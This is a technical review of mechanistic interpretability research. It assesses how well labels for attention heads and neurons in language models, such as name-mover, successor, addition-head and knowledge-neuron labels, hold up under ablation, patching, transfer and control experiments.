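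Even a precise description can hold on constructed inputs and fit ordinary text badly. Another head seemed to attend to the item that does not belong. In 185 sentences that named a country and listed four of its cities and one foreign city, the head attended from the country's name to the foreign city 98% of the time. The pattern was much less clear in ordinary text, and some of the passages with the strongest attention were not about places. A third head, known for tracking line length, also linked the two tokens of years such as 1776 and the parts of long words. Its attention was strong only for years from 1000 to 1986.

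## Name-mover and successor heads: one attention pattern, different effects across models

The induction test needs only random tokens, so researchers can run it on any transformer. The label "name-mover head", however, comes from one type of sentence in one small model. Researchers can look for name-movers in other models by searching for heads with the same attention pattern, but removing these heads has had quite different effects from model to model.

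### The indirect-object circuit

In the indirect-object task, a model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the name that is not the subject of the second clause, here "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how GPT-2 small does this. They found a circuit, or group of cooperating components, made up of 26 heads in seven roles. Together, the heads find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other.

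At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and detect the repetition. Previous-token and induction heads detect it by another route. These induction heads pass the usual test on random tokens, but here they supply the position of the first "John" instead of a token to copy. At the end of the prompt, S-inhibition (subject-inhibition) heads attend to the second "John" and reduce the name-movers' attention to both Johns. The name-mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Negative name-movers lower the logit of the name they attend to, perhaps to keep the model from being too confident.

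Wang and colleagues had three kinds of evidence for the name-mover label. On average, the three heads gave 59% of their attention to the correct name. When the researchers passed names through the heads' output weights, the same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Finally, they used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes what a head sends along only one route. It showed that these heads directly raised the logit difference, the correct name's logit minus the subject's.

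### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues then removed all three name-movers at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. The researchers selected the eight with the largest direct effect after the removal and called them backup name-movers. Before the removal, four of the eight already behaved much like name-movers, while the rest did other things, such as copying both names equally.

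The 5% figure is misleading on its own because it could lead someone to conclude that name-movers hardly matter. Removing a single backup head from the intact model would be just as misleading, since that head's role appears only when the main heads are gone.

In some models this compensation is complete. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, removed heads that retrieve the correct name from six Pythia models and compared the models at the same amount of damage, a direct loss of 0.5 logits. In the 410-million-parameter model, the rest of the network restored about 0.55 logits, so the model did slightly better at the task than before. In the 12-billion-parameter model, a loss of about 0.38 logits remained. Part of the repair came from copy-suppression heads, which normally suppress the name the model is about to output and suppress it less when it is weaker.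 Most of the rest came from other components that increased their contributions. Heads can therefore do what their label claims even if removing them has no net effect or improves performance.

### Altered prompts

The procedure should fail if both names occur twice, for example if "Mary was happy" comes just before John gives away the drink. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) found in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* that GPT-2 small still prefers "Mary" on about 89% of such prompts. They also ran the 2022 circuit alone, replacing everything outside it with averages. The circuit did better than the full model it was meant to explain, with a logit difference of 2.72 against 2.12. With a third "Mary" in the prompt, the logit differences were 3.17 for the circuit and 1.23 for the full model.

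The circuit's advantage was an artefact of the averaging, which had cut the route from the second "Mary" to the duplicate-token heads. The circuit could therefore detect only the repeated "John", the name it needed to discard. Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits on the altered prompts and found the same 26 heads, with 10 or 20 extra connections. The role labels fit the altered prompts better than the account of how the heads work together did. The S-inhibition label needs a small correction, because one of these heads split its attention about evenly between the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, so it seems to respond to repeated names in general rather than to subjects.

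The roles also recur in other models. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, studied Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters at many checkpoints. Name-mover heads appeared at similar points in training across sizes, during or just before the models learned the task. Individual heads sometimes lost a role and others took it up, but the overall procedure stayed the same. Tigges and colleagues used path patching to confirm that the roles existed in these models before scoring how well heads fit them.

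### Finding the roles by attention alone

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, asked what happens when the search relies on attention patterns. The study covers three models with about a billion active parameters: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. The last is a mixture-of-experts model, which has 7 billion parameters but sends each token through only 8 of 64 alternative sub-networks. There are four tasks:

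- **Indirect object:** the task described above.
- **Greater-than:** continue "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.
- **Successor:** give the next item in a sequence such as days or numbers.
- **Variable binding:** read that one person lives in one city and a second person in another, then complete "lives in" for one of them.

For general patterns such as attending to the previous token, the role score is a ratio:

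selectivity = attention to the target position / average attention to other positions

A head counts as a previous-token head if attention to the previous token is its strongest pattern and scores at least 100. The cut-off for induction heads is 50. Xu's companion paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), gives the score's denominator as 1/(T − k) for a text of T tokens with k targets. The program can't have used that denominator, because it would limit scores to 255 on the paper's 256-token texts, and some reported scores are in the millions. The program probably divides by the head's measured attention to other positions, which would produce an enormous score when the head gives those positions almost no attention.

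The indirect-object roles have their own formulas, both measured from the last token of the prompt:

name-mover selectivity = attention to the indirect object / attention to the subject

S-inhibition selectivity = attention to the subject / attention to the indirect object

The subject occurs twice, and the formulas use whichever mention gets more attention. If a head gives "Mary" 0.40 of its attention and the two mentions of "John" 0.05 and 0.02, its name-mover selectivity is 8. S-inhibition candidates must score at least 2 and give the subject at least 0.1 of their attention. The name-mover formula has no minimum for attention, so a head that gives "Mary" 0.008 and each "John" 0.001 would also score 8.

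Both formulas leave out most of the 2022 evidence. They don't measure whether a name-mover candidate copies names, or whether an S-inhibition candidate changes where the name-movers attend. A head that attends to "John" and copies it would pass as an S-inhibition head.

For each role, Xu removed the top five heads together by replacing their outputs with averages over the task's prompts. Xu also ran a matched-random control with ten draws of five heads. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the mean and standard deviation of the random draws in brackets.

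| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Name-mover pattern | +7 (+2.7 ± 4.0) | −17 (−9.6 ± 8.8) | −18 (−0.5 ± 5.1) |
| S-inhibition pattern | −33 (−4.4 ± 7.3) | −32 (−6.6 ± 9.3) | +1 (−10.6 ± 13.5) |

The strength of the name-mover pattern is a poor predictor of how much removing the heads that show it hurts a model. Pythia's most selective head has a selectivity of about 20, compared with 4 in OLMo and 8 in OLMoE, but Pythia does no worse without its name-mover-pattern heads. OLMo loses 17 points without its own, which is within one standard deviation of the loss from removing random heads. OLMoE is the only model in which removing these heads clearly does more damage than removing random ones.

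### What the Pythia result means

Xu classes Pythia's name-mover-pattern heads as merely correlated with the task. On this reading, earlier layers have already computed the answer, and the late heads attend to "Mary" without contributing much. The gain of 7 points is only about one standard deviation above the average for random heads, so it is not evidence that these heads interfere with the task.

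Compensation by other heads could also produce this null result. Gupta and colleagues found that in the three smallest Pythia models they tested, including the one Xu used, the extra contribution from other heads was about as large as the damage that remained after copy suppression eased. Their experiment differs from Xu's in how they chose heads and in setting the heads' outputs to zero, but a null result in this model is close to what we would expect even if the heads were working name-movers.

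Xu's own data also suggest that the name-mover-pattern heads contribute to the prediction. Removing the S-inhibition-pattern heads from Pythia lowers performance by 33 points. Removing both groups lowers it by 53 points and turns the average logit difference from +4.00 to −0.47, so that the model prefers the wrong name. If the name-mover-pattern heads contributed nothing, removing them as well should not lower performance by a further 20 points. Xu also describes this late pathway as redundant and able to drive the prediction, which is hard to reconcile with calling half of it a correlate. Xu doesn't report a random control for removing both groups at once, which would help settle the question.

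The large effect of removing the previous-token heads should be interpreted with similar caution. The effect is fairly specific, since removing the same heads leaves Pythia's greater-than accuracy unchanged. But Wang and colleagues' circuit also includes previous-token heads, at an early step that later steps depend on. Removing an early step can do more harm than removing a later one that has backups, even if two models follow the same procedure. The comparison is also uneven, because the previous-token groups have eight or nine heads and the others have five. Xu reports the ten random draws only for the smaller groups.

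OLMo gives better evidence of a real difference between models, since removing its previous-token heads does no harm. One possible explanation, which Xu did not test, is that OLMo detects the repeated name through duplicate-token heads, which do this in GPT-2 small without relying on previous-token heads.

The evidence is stronger for S-inhibition heads than for name-movers. S-inhibition heads have clear effects in Pythia and OLMo, and *Detection Without Suppression*, which follows the task through 15 training runs, reports that they eventually contribute 10.8 times as much to the logit difference as name-movers. For a period early in training, models choose the right name less often than chance. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) found that some heads in Pythia favour the repeated subject during this period. The models seem to learn to copy names before they learn which name to leave out.

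### Accuracy and margin

In OLMoE, removing the S-inhibition-pattern heads cuts the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95 but leaves accuracy almost unchanged, because the correct name still has the higher logit. A researcher who measured only accuracy would conclude that these heads do nothing.

Accuracy is a poor measure of how well OLMoE chooses between the two names. The model ranks the correct name above the subject on 99.6% of prompts, but its accuracy is only 58.6% because it often ranks another word, such as a function word, above both names. Removing its previous-token heads raises accuracy by 26 points. Nearly all of that gain must come from prompts on which a word that was neither name had ranked first, because the model almost never ranked the wrong name above the correct one to begin with. The heads may affect whether OLMoE outputs a name at all, which is a different function from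 choosing between two names.

The greater-than task shows the same split. In Pythia, removing the five heads that attend most selectively to the starting year lowers accuracy by 69 points, while removing random heads does not lower it, so here the attention pattern identifies heads that matter. The same procedure in OLMo lowers accuracy by 0.6 points but reduces a margin of 5 logits by about 2. In OLMoE, the ranking depends on the measure. Removing its previous-token heads lowers accuracy slightly more than removing its greater-than heads (6.0 points against 4.6, a difference of seven prompts out of 500) but reduces the margin slightly less (2.21 logits against 2.33). Xu lists the previous-token heads as the main cause and uses this as one of three cases to support the hypothesis that mixture-of-experts models rely on previous-token heads for such tasks. The other two cases, successor and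 variable binding, have much larger gaps.

### Two scores for successor heads

In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) described heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "2" into "3". They scored each head by its output. They ran a token such as "Monday" through the model's first MLP and the head's output weights, then checked whether "Tuesday" got a higher logit than every other day. A head's successor score is the share of tokens that pass this test, across numbers, days, months, letters and similar sequences, and heads that score above half are successor heads. They found such heads in models from several families, with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, so the role recurs widely when researchers define it by output.

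Xu instead looks for heads that attend from the last item to itself, because a successor head must read the current item to increment it. This criterion is much looser, since many heads with other functions also attend to the current token. In Pythia, the top candidate gives 91% of its attention to the previous token and only 7% to the current one. It scores well because the remaining positions get almost no attention, so 7% is large by comparison. Xu's companion paper lists the same head as Pythia's strongest previous-token head. This is a clear failure of discriminant validity, because a head with an extreme score for one role ranks first for another.

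The ablations don't show that the label is correct. Removing the five candidates lowers Pythia's score by 38 points, but removing random heads from the same layers lowers it by 21 on average, with a standard deviation of 29.5. In OLMo, all five candidates are in the first layer. Removing them lowers the score by 81 points, while removing five random first-layer heads lowers it by 57.5. Heads in that layer do basic processing of the input, so almost any removal there is destructive. Xu acknowledges that the matched-random control is weak for such heads.

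A head with a high output-based score can still have other functions. Gould and colleagues examined the top successor head of Pythia-1.4B on ordinary text and found that it also helped to complete acronyms, for instance predicting "MR" after "Medical Research Council Technology (". The successor label is accurate, but succession made up only 38% of the head's total benefit to the model's predictions.

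### Heads whose removal helps

On the variable-binding task, Pythia outputs the right city only 49% of the time. Xu removed the five heads that attend most selectively to that city, the natural candidates for finding the answer, and accuracy rose to 86.4%.

Xu's explanation involves attention sinks. A head's attention weights must add up to one, and many heads in trained models put most of their weight on the first token whatever the text contains. Xu's criterion for such heads requires a first-token selectivity of at least 30, and 54% of the heads in Pythia 1B, 68% in OLMoE and 78% in OLMo meet it. Four of the five removed heads also meet it. Xu argues that these heads mainly write a signal related to the first token, which competes with the model's processing of the cities, and that their attention to the right city is incidental.

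The evidence for this is mixed. When Xu excluded first-token heads and took the next best candidates, removing them lowered accuracy by 16 points, as expected if those heads help. But the fifth head in the original group is an induction head, and removing it alone also raised accuracy, even though it belongs to the second group too. Another difficulty is that the ablation replaced each head's output with its average, which preserves whatever the head writes on every prompt and so would leave much of a constant sink signal in place. The five original heads also gave the right city only 1.2 to 1.4 times as much attention as the wrong one, so they may have been passing on both cities and making the choice between them less clear.

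Excluding first-token heads doesn't work as a general remedy either. In OLMo, all five variable-binding candidates are first-token heads, and removing them lowers performance by 27 points. Tested individually, three help the task, one hinders it and one has no effect. The candidates left after excluding first-token heads have almost no effect. So a label based on a head's strongest pattern can hide the function that matters. Xu's companion paper describes a head in the 410-million-parameter Pythia that has a first-token selectivity of 287 and an induction selectivity of 124. Its best label is "first-token", but removing it halves the model's success at induction. Another paper in the series, *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026), therefore selects every head above the threshold for the role being studied, whatever its strongest pattern.

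### Five outcomes

Xu sorts the results into five outcomes. The ratios in the table compare the effect of removing the candidate heads with the average effect of removing random heads.

| Outcome | Xu's criterion, shortened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Primary cause | Largest effect for that model and task; ratio of at least 3 | Name-mover pattern in OLMoE |
| Secondary cause | Usually at least 10 points; ratio of at least 3; another group has a larger effect | S-inhibition pattern in Pythia |
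| Correlate | Expected attention pattern, little or no effect | Name-mover pattern in Pythia |
| Interferer | Removal improves accuracy, both for the group and for single heads | Variable-binding heads in Pythia |
| Null | Within about one standard deviation of random heads; ratio of at most 2 | Successor heads in OLMoE |

These categories are more useful than a simple verdict of "circuit found" or "not found", but Xu does not apply them consistently. The paper lists S-inhibition in OLMo as a primary cause with an infinite ratio, a figure that came from a single random draw in which removing other heads raised accuracy by 5 points. With ten draws the ratio is 4.8, which still meets the criterion for a primary cause. Xu calls OLMo's name-mover pattern a partial secondary cause, although its ratio of 1.8 fits the criterion for a null result better. Xu's summary grid shows the successor heads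 of Pythia (ratio 1.8) and OLMo (1.4) as the leading groups for their task.

The ratio is a fragile statistic because it grows without limit as the effect of the random heads approaches zero. Name-movers in OLMoE have a ratio of 34, compared with 7.4 for S-inhibition heads in Pythia, but the OLMoE result is slightly weaker when measured in standard deviations of the random draws (about 3.4, compared with 3.9). A single draw can also be badly misleading. In one control for Xu's companion paper, removing a random set of heads raised Pythia's accuracy on an induction task from 4% to 36%, while eight other draws averaged 8%.

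A more basic problem is that none of the five outcomes describes a backup head. Removing a backup head alone has no effect, so it would count as a correlate or a null. Xu also notes that the interferer category is based on one clear case.

### How far the comparison reaches

Xu reports that "GPT-2 124M" fails the indirect-object task, with 13% accuracy and a preference for the right name on only 57% of prompts. This model is very probably not GPT-2 small, in which Wang and colleagues found the 2022 circuit, so Xu's result has no bearing on that circuit. The companion paper uses the name "GPT-2 124M" for a model of the same size and design that someone else trained on a different collection of web text. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small preferred the right name on 99.3% of prompts, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) measured its accuracy at about 80%.

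Xu's comparison lacks a positive control. Researchers know the name-mover and S-inhibition heads best in GPT-2 small, but Xu doesn't report whether the attention formulas pick out those heads there. Xu also set the induction cut-off of 50 on the 410-million-parameter Pythia and used it unchanged on the larger models. A later check found that this cut-off captured nearly all of the effect in each larger model, although in Pythia 1B it picked out only three of the six heads in the full set, which were found with a cut-off of 30.

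Each of the three models also comes from a single training run. For the companion paper, Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model six times, from different random starting points, to retrieve a code word. All six runs learned the task, but the method picked out different heads in each. In one run they were all in the first layer, and in the other five they were in the last three of the model's eight layers. Some of the differences between Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE may therefore be ones that would also appear between two training runs of Pythia 1B.

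## Heads said to carry out an operation: four kinds of evidence that come apart

Labels such as "addition head" are harder to check than "induction head" because adding has no characteristic attention pattern, so researchers rely on experiments. They may find that removing a head harms arithmetic, that a probe can read the task from the head's activation, and that restoring the activation repairs the harm. In *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Philip Quirke tests whether such a head also carries the operation, by moving its activation into another prompt and checking whether the model performs the operation there. None of the heads Quirke tested transferred the operation cleanly.

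The study uses three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral) and five families of prompts: arithmetic, comparisons, digit properties such as odd or even, dates, and clock times. A sixth family, factual questions, serves as a control. To choose heads, Quirke sets a head's output to zero and measures the drop in the log-probability of the correct answer in each family, in nats. A drop of one nat divides the probability by about 2.7. A head's selectivity is the drop in the target family minus the largest drop in any other family.

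Removing one first-layer head in Mistral lowers performance on arithmetic by 0.877 nats, but it lowers performance on another family by almost exactly as much. The head's selectivity, which is the difference between the two, is therefore only 0.001. A researcher who tested only arithmetic would have mistaken it for a head specific to arithmetic. This search found a cleanly selective set of five heads in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and family.

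### What each test permits

| Evidence | Test | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Remove the head | The model's answers to these prompts depend on it |
| Decodability | Train a linear probe on its activation | Information about the task is readable there |
| Repair in the same prompt | Remove the head, then restore its original activation at some tokens only | The head's contribution matters at those tokens |
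| Transfer to another prompt | Move its activation from a prompt that asks for one operation into a prompt that asks for another | The activation carries the choice of operation, provided the answer switches and matched controls have less effect |

Repair adds to the evidence of necessity only by helping to show when the head matters, during the prompt or during the answer. It doesn't show what the head contributes, because restoring the activation at every token would undo the removal completely, whatever the head does.

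Decodability is even weaker evidence about a particular head. Probes on the selected sets of heads identified a prompt's family 76% to 93% of the time, but Quirke found the families at least as easy to separate using random heads from the same layers. A probe may also detect something broader than the label claims. In Mistral, a probe on the set chosen for comparisons identifies the family 91% of the time, but a probe on that set's leading head identifies *which* comparison the prompt asks for only 4% of the time, when guessing among the five would give 20%. Quirke's summary still credits that head with decodability.

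### A head for adding times

Quirke's main example comes from Qwen's clock-time prompts, which ask what time it is some hours before or after a given time. Removing the five selected heads lowers the correct answer's log-probability by 1.875 nats on these prompts, leaving it with about 15% of its former probability. The drop is no more than 0.486 nats for any other prompt family. Restoring the activation of the leading head, L0H0 in the first layer, over the prompt reverses 0.82 of the damage from removing it, while restoring it over the answer reverses only 0.06. The head therefore seems to act while the model processes the question, as expected of a head that registers which operation to perform.

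Suppose one prompt asks for the time three hours after 5:00 and another asks for the time three hours before. Quirke runs the addition prompt, records L0H0's activation and inserts it into the subtraction prompt. If the head carries "add", the model's answer should shift from 2:00 towards 8:00. In such tests, the log-probability of the source prompt's answer rose by 1.209, which more than triples its probability. On its own, this result would suggest that the activation had transferred addition.

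The control repeats the procedure with two prompts that ask for the same operation but differ in other ways. If the first result came from moving "add", the effect should be much smaller here, because the operation does not change. Instead, the source answer rose by 1.338. Moving all five heads gave the same pattern, with a rise of 1.328 when the operations differed and 1.600 when they matched. Moving L0H0 raises the source answer whether or not the operation changes, so the rise is not evidence that the head carries addition.

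If the head had computed the sum, that would explain a rise in its own answer in both conditions, but not the rise in answers that were impossible or in the wrong format. Quirke concludes that the patch moves broad context from the source prompt. A first-layer head is also unlikely to compute sums, since it reads the tokens before any other layer has processed them.

Quirke gives no confidence intervals for these head transfers, so the control's lead of 0.129 may be noise. Even so, supporting the label would require a clear lead over the control. The summary of the probes also doesn't report how well L0H0's activation distinguishes addition from subtraction. If the activation doesn't contain that distinction, no transfer could have moved it.

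### The other heads

In the main comparison, all eight of the heads or sets of heads that matter mostly during the prompt fail the transfer test. These failures are not all independent, because some sets contain heads that also appear alone and the eight cover only five combinations of model and family.

Some of the transfers have almost no effect. Quirke recovers all of a Llama digit-property head's damage by restoring it over the prompt, but moving it to a prompt about a different property changes the source answer's log-probability by only 0.001. Moving a Mistral head for dates produces the same change. The Mistral result is unsurprising, because a probe on that head identifies whether a question asks about "before" or "after" only 56% of the time.

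Other transfers have effects beyond the intended one. Patching Mistral's five comparison heads changed the top answer on about 10% of prompts and lowered accuracy from 73.0% to 64.5%. Quirke then used source prompts that asked for a different operation but had the same answer as the target. If the patch had carried only the answer, accuracy should not have fallen, but it fell by more than before, from 72.5% to 60.0%.

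Qwen's leading arithmetic head matters almost entirely while the model produces the answer, so Quirke does not treat it as a candidate for carrying the operation. The head is selective for arithmetic when measured by log-probability but not when measured by the number of wrong outputs, since removing it spoiled 9.2% of arithmetic answers and up to 10.0% of answers in the control families, mostly about times.

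The full transfer test, with its matched controls, covers roughly 8 of the 15 combinations of three models and five families, and the main table of transfer results lists six. The results show that a head can pass the first three tests and fail the fourth, but they don't establish that the models lack portable operations.

### A patch that works for the wrong reason

Quirke moved a head's whole activation in these tests. Researchers often prefer to move a single direction within an activation, since one component may hold several kinds of information. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can produce the intended answer through a route the model does not normally use. For a direction v of length one, the patch is

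patched activation = target activation + (p_source − p_target) v

where p is the size of an activation's component along v.

Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x. It computes three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs the third plus twice the second. The third value carries x to the output. The first is disconnected, because the output doesn't depend on it. The second is dormant, meaning that it is always zero but would change the output if it were not.

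A target input of 1 gives hidden values (1, 0, 1), and a source input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Patching the target along the direction halfway between the first two hidden axes changes its values to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would for an input of 5, even though the third value, which normally carries the signal, is still 1. The patch takes the difference between the inputs from the first value, which is disconnected from the output, and changes the output through the second, which is dormant.

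Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find where the model stores the order of the two names. DAS trains a direction so that patching it changes the output as desired. They tried it on the layer-8 MLP, which earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and on the residual stream just after it. The table shows how much of the correct name's lead over the wrong one each patch removed. Above 100%, the wrong name leads on average, as it should after a successful patch.

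| What they moved | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect comes from a component that later layers don't use, and patching the whole MLP activation improves the model's performance slightly. The residual-stream direction passes both checks. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which is strong evidence that a patch can work without locating anything the model has learned.

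Several developers of DAS objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They reject the word "illusion" and regard such effects as facts about how networks distribute information. They point out that the MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, and they take this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that half the lead is a lot for one component, since several usually contribute. Wu, Geiger and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, on factual recall, for training each direction on a single pair of facts and testing it on the same pair.

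Wu and colleagues also argue that the check for disconnected parts rejects good directions. In the copying network, they remove the disconnected part from the direction of the third value, which carries the signal, and the patched output drops from 5 to 1.8. But the output drops only because they leave the shortened direction at its reduced length. The patching formula requires a length of one, and rescaling the direction to that length brings the output back to 5. The misleading direction, treated the same way, also gives 5, so the check can't distinguish the two directions in this small network. The evidence from GPT-2 is better because the whole-activation patch provides an independent comparison there.

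The two sides later moved closer. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also co-wrote the conference version by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), which adds that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. Christopher Potts, who also co-wrote the reply, helped write a broader study, *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025), which found that several common interventions produce activations unlike any the model produces naturally. Some of these departures are harmless because they don't affect later layers. Others switch on units that are inactive on all natural inputs, and the output can still match the researcher's prediction exactly. Researchers therefore need to check a successful transfer separately before using it to support a label.

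### Could the test have succeeded?

A transfer may fail because the method cannot detect a portable operation, even if one exists. Quirke ran two positive controls. The first added a known function vector, a direction that represents a task, to Qwen prompts that did not specify the task, and success on comparisons rose from 0.267 to 0.800. The same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison. For a transfer to succeed in the head experiments, the moved state had to override a request already in the prompt, which is the harder case.

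For the second control, Quirke trained a two-layer model on addition and subtraction from three random starting points. All three versions learned the task perfectly, but only one stored the choice of operation compactly in the residual stream. In that version, shifting the stored state switched the operation at a rate of 0.94, against 0.33 for the most effective random shift of the same size. This shows that a request can be overridden, at least by shifting a residual-stream state in one tiny model. Neither control shows that the method would detect an operation carried by attention heads in a 7-billion-parameter model.

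Work on other tasks suggests that heads can carry such states. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) gave models triples of arbitrary tokens that followed the rule ABA or ABB. In Llama 3.1 8B, moving the outputs of a few heads from a prompt with ten examples to a prompt with one raised accuracy on ABA from 60% to 83%, even when the two prompts shared no tokens. The heads evidently carried the rule rather than particular tokens, but the receiving prompt already followed the same rule, so there was no conflicting rule to override.

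Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, overrode a request in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Each prompt listed several items and then made a request such as "find the fruit". A head sets its attention by comparing a query, computed at the current token, with keys at earlier tokens. They moved the queries of 79 heads from a fruit prompt into a prompt that asked for a vehicle from a different list. In 86.3% of cases, the model then preferred the fruit in the new list to every other item there. Moving the queries of random heads never had this effect. The lists shared no items, so the patch could not have just carried over the first prompt's answer. Removing the 79 heads cut accuracy to 22.5%, compared with 99.6% when random heads were removed, so these heads pass both the necessity and transfer tests.

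The difference from Quirke's results may come from the method as much as from the heads. Sharma and colleagues chose heads that succeeded at transfer, while Quirke chose heads whose removal caused damage, and different selection methods often pick out different heads. Sharma and colleagues also found that patching one head often had too little effect because the other heads counteracted the change. Transfer fell almost to zero when the question came before the list, apparently because the model then marks the matching items as it processes them. Quirke's comparison prompts also seem to put the question first.

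Results from GPT-2 small are another reason not to expect much from a single head. Wu and colleagues found that patching a direction in the layer-8 attention output changed the predicted name as intended in about 48% of cases. The success rate was 0% for each head in that layer alone and below 20% for the two most important heads together. Testing one head at a time would have missed information that the layer carried.

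### Which reading of the label fails

A head can contribute to a model's computation even if its activation would be meaningless in another prompt. It may keep track of context that later layers need, or supply one part of a state that several heads build together. It may also perform an operation without representing the request for it. For example, an induction head outputs the token it has copied, so moving its activation to another prompt would transfer that token but not the induction procedure, which is in the head's weights.

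Failure to transfer is therefore evidence against one strong reading of "addition head", that the head's activation causes the rest of the model to add. Given the matched control, the evidence doesn't support that reading for L0H0. None of Quirke's tests contradicts the weaker claim that Qwen relies on L0H0 when processing questions about clock times.

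## Early neuron labels: stored facts and descriptions written by GPT-4

The best-known early attempts to label individual neurons date from 2021 to 2023. They used BERT, which fills in blanks in sentences, and GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter relative of GPT-2 small. Both models are now obsolete and the labels are mostly of historical interest, but researchers still use the tests that exposed the labels' weaknesses.

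### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons with which BERT expresses particular facts. They gave it prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and scored each of its 36,864 MLP neurons by its contribution to the probability of the correct answer:

attribution of neuron i = w̄ᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂P(αw̄ᵢ)/∂wᵢ dα

Here w̄ᵢ is the neuron's normal activation, and P(v) is the probability of "Dublin" when the neuron is set to v. The formula adds up the changes in probability as the neuron is raised from zero to its normal activation. Because nothing else changes, the total is P(w̄ᵢ) − P(0). If BERT gives "Dublin" a probability of 0.60 normally and 0.45 with the neuron at zero, the neuron scores 0.15.

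For each prompt, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored above a fifth of the highest score. To exclude neurons that respond to wording or grammar, they did this for several wordings of the same fact and kept only the neurons that passed on more than 70% of them. They then adjusted the 70% cut-off until the average number of neurons per fact was between two and five.

These thresholds limit what the results can show. A cut-off set at a fifth of the highest score always selects at least one neuron, even if the highest-scoring neuron has a tiny effect. The procedure was also tuned to return about four neurons per fact, so the final average of 4.13 is not evidence that BERT stores facts in a few neurons.

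The main test suppressed a fact's neurons by setting them to zero, which lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average. Doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Changing a comparison group of neurons, chosen for their high activation, had almost no effect. However, the attribution score used to select the fact's neurons already measures what happens when a neuron is set to zero, so suppression largely repeats that measurement. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, this makes it closer to a test of reliability than of convergent validity.

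A more independent test used text from the web. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 on texts that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, and 0.019 on texts chosen only for mentioning the first part. But Dai and colleagues hid the answer (Dublin, in this example) in the first group and random words in the second, so a neuron that helps BERT predict any city name might show the same difference.

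They also had some discriminant evidence. Two facts about different relations, such as a capital and a birthplace, shared only 0.09 neurons on average, while two facts about the same relation shared 1.23. So some of a fact's neurons seem to be tied to its relation, but most do not. When the researchers erased the 20 neurons most often linked to a relation, BERT's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose by 37% to 141% on that relation and 1% to 10% on others.

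Finally, they tried to replace facts by subtracting the old answer's vector from the neurons' output weights and adding eight times the new answer's vector. The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. Random neurons are a weak control because many may be barely active on the prompt, in which case editing their output weights would have little effect. Editing other strongly active neurons would have been a fairer comparison.

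### The same search applied to grammar

A procedure that measures stored facts should find little when there is no fact to find. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* by running the same search on English grammar. In "Carl cures those horses", for example, the plural noun requires "those" rather than "that". They searched for neurons that supported the right choice across 1,000 such sentences.

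The search found a neuron for plurals and another for singulars. The plural neuron appeared for every noun paired with "these" or "those", and the singular neuron for 93% of those paired with "this" and 75% of those paired with "that". Neither appeared for nouns of the opposite number. Setting the plural neuron to zero also made BERT less likely to use plural words that the search had not used, such as "both" and "several". The neurons for grammar were about as localised as those for facts and were in the same upper layers.

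This is a failure of discriminant validity. The search seems to return neurons for whatever a set of prompts has in common. Prompts about Ireland's capital share the fact, but also the answer word and the words that usually accompany it. Niu and colleagues found signs that such associations matter. When they suppressed the plural neuron, "scattered" also became less likely, although the word is more common with plural nouns but also grammatical with singular ones, as in "scattered rioting". They concluded that these neurons hold "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

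Dai and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They called their studies preliminary and wrote that the method would also apply to other types of knowledge. If knowledge includes grammar, the number neurons extend their finding. But then "knowledge neuron" means little more than a neuron that reliably affects an answer, and most readers would take the name to mean more than that.

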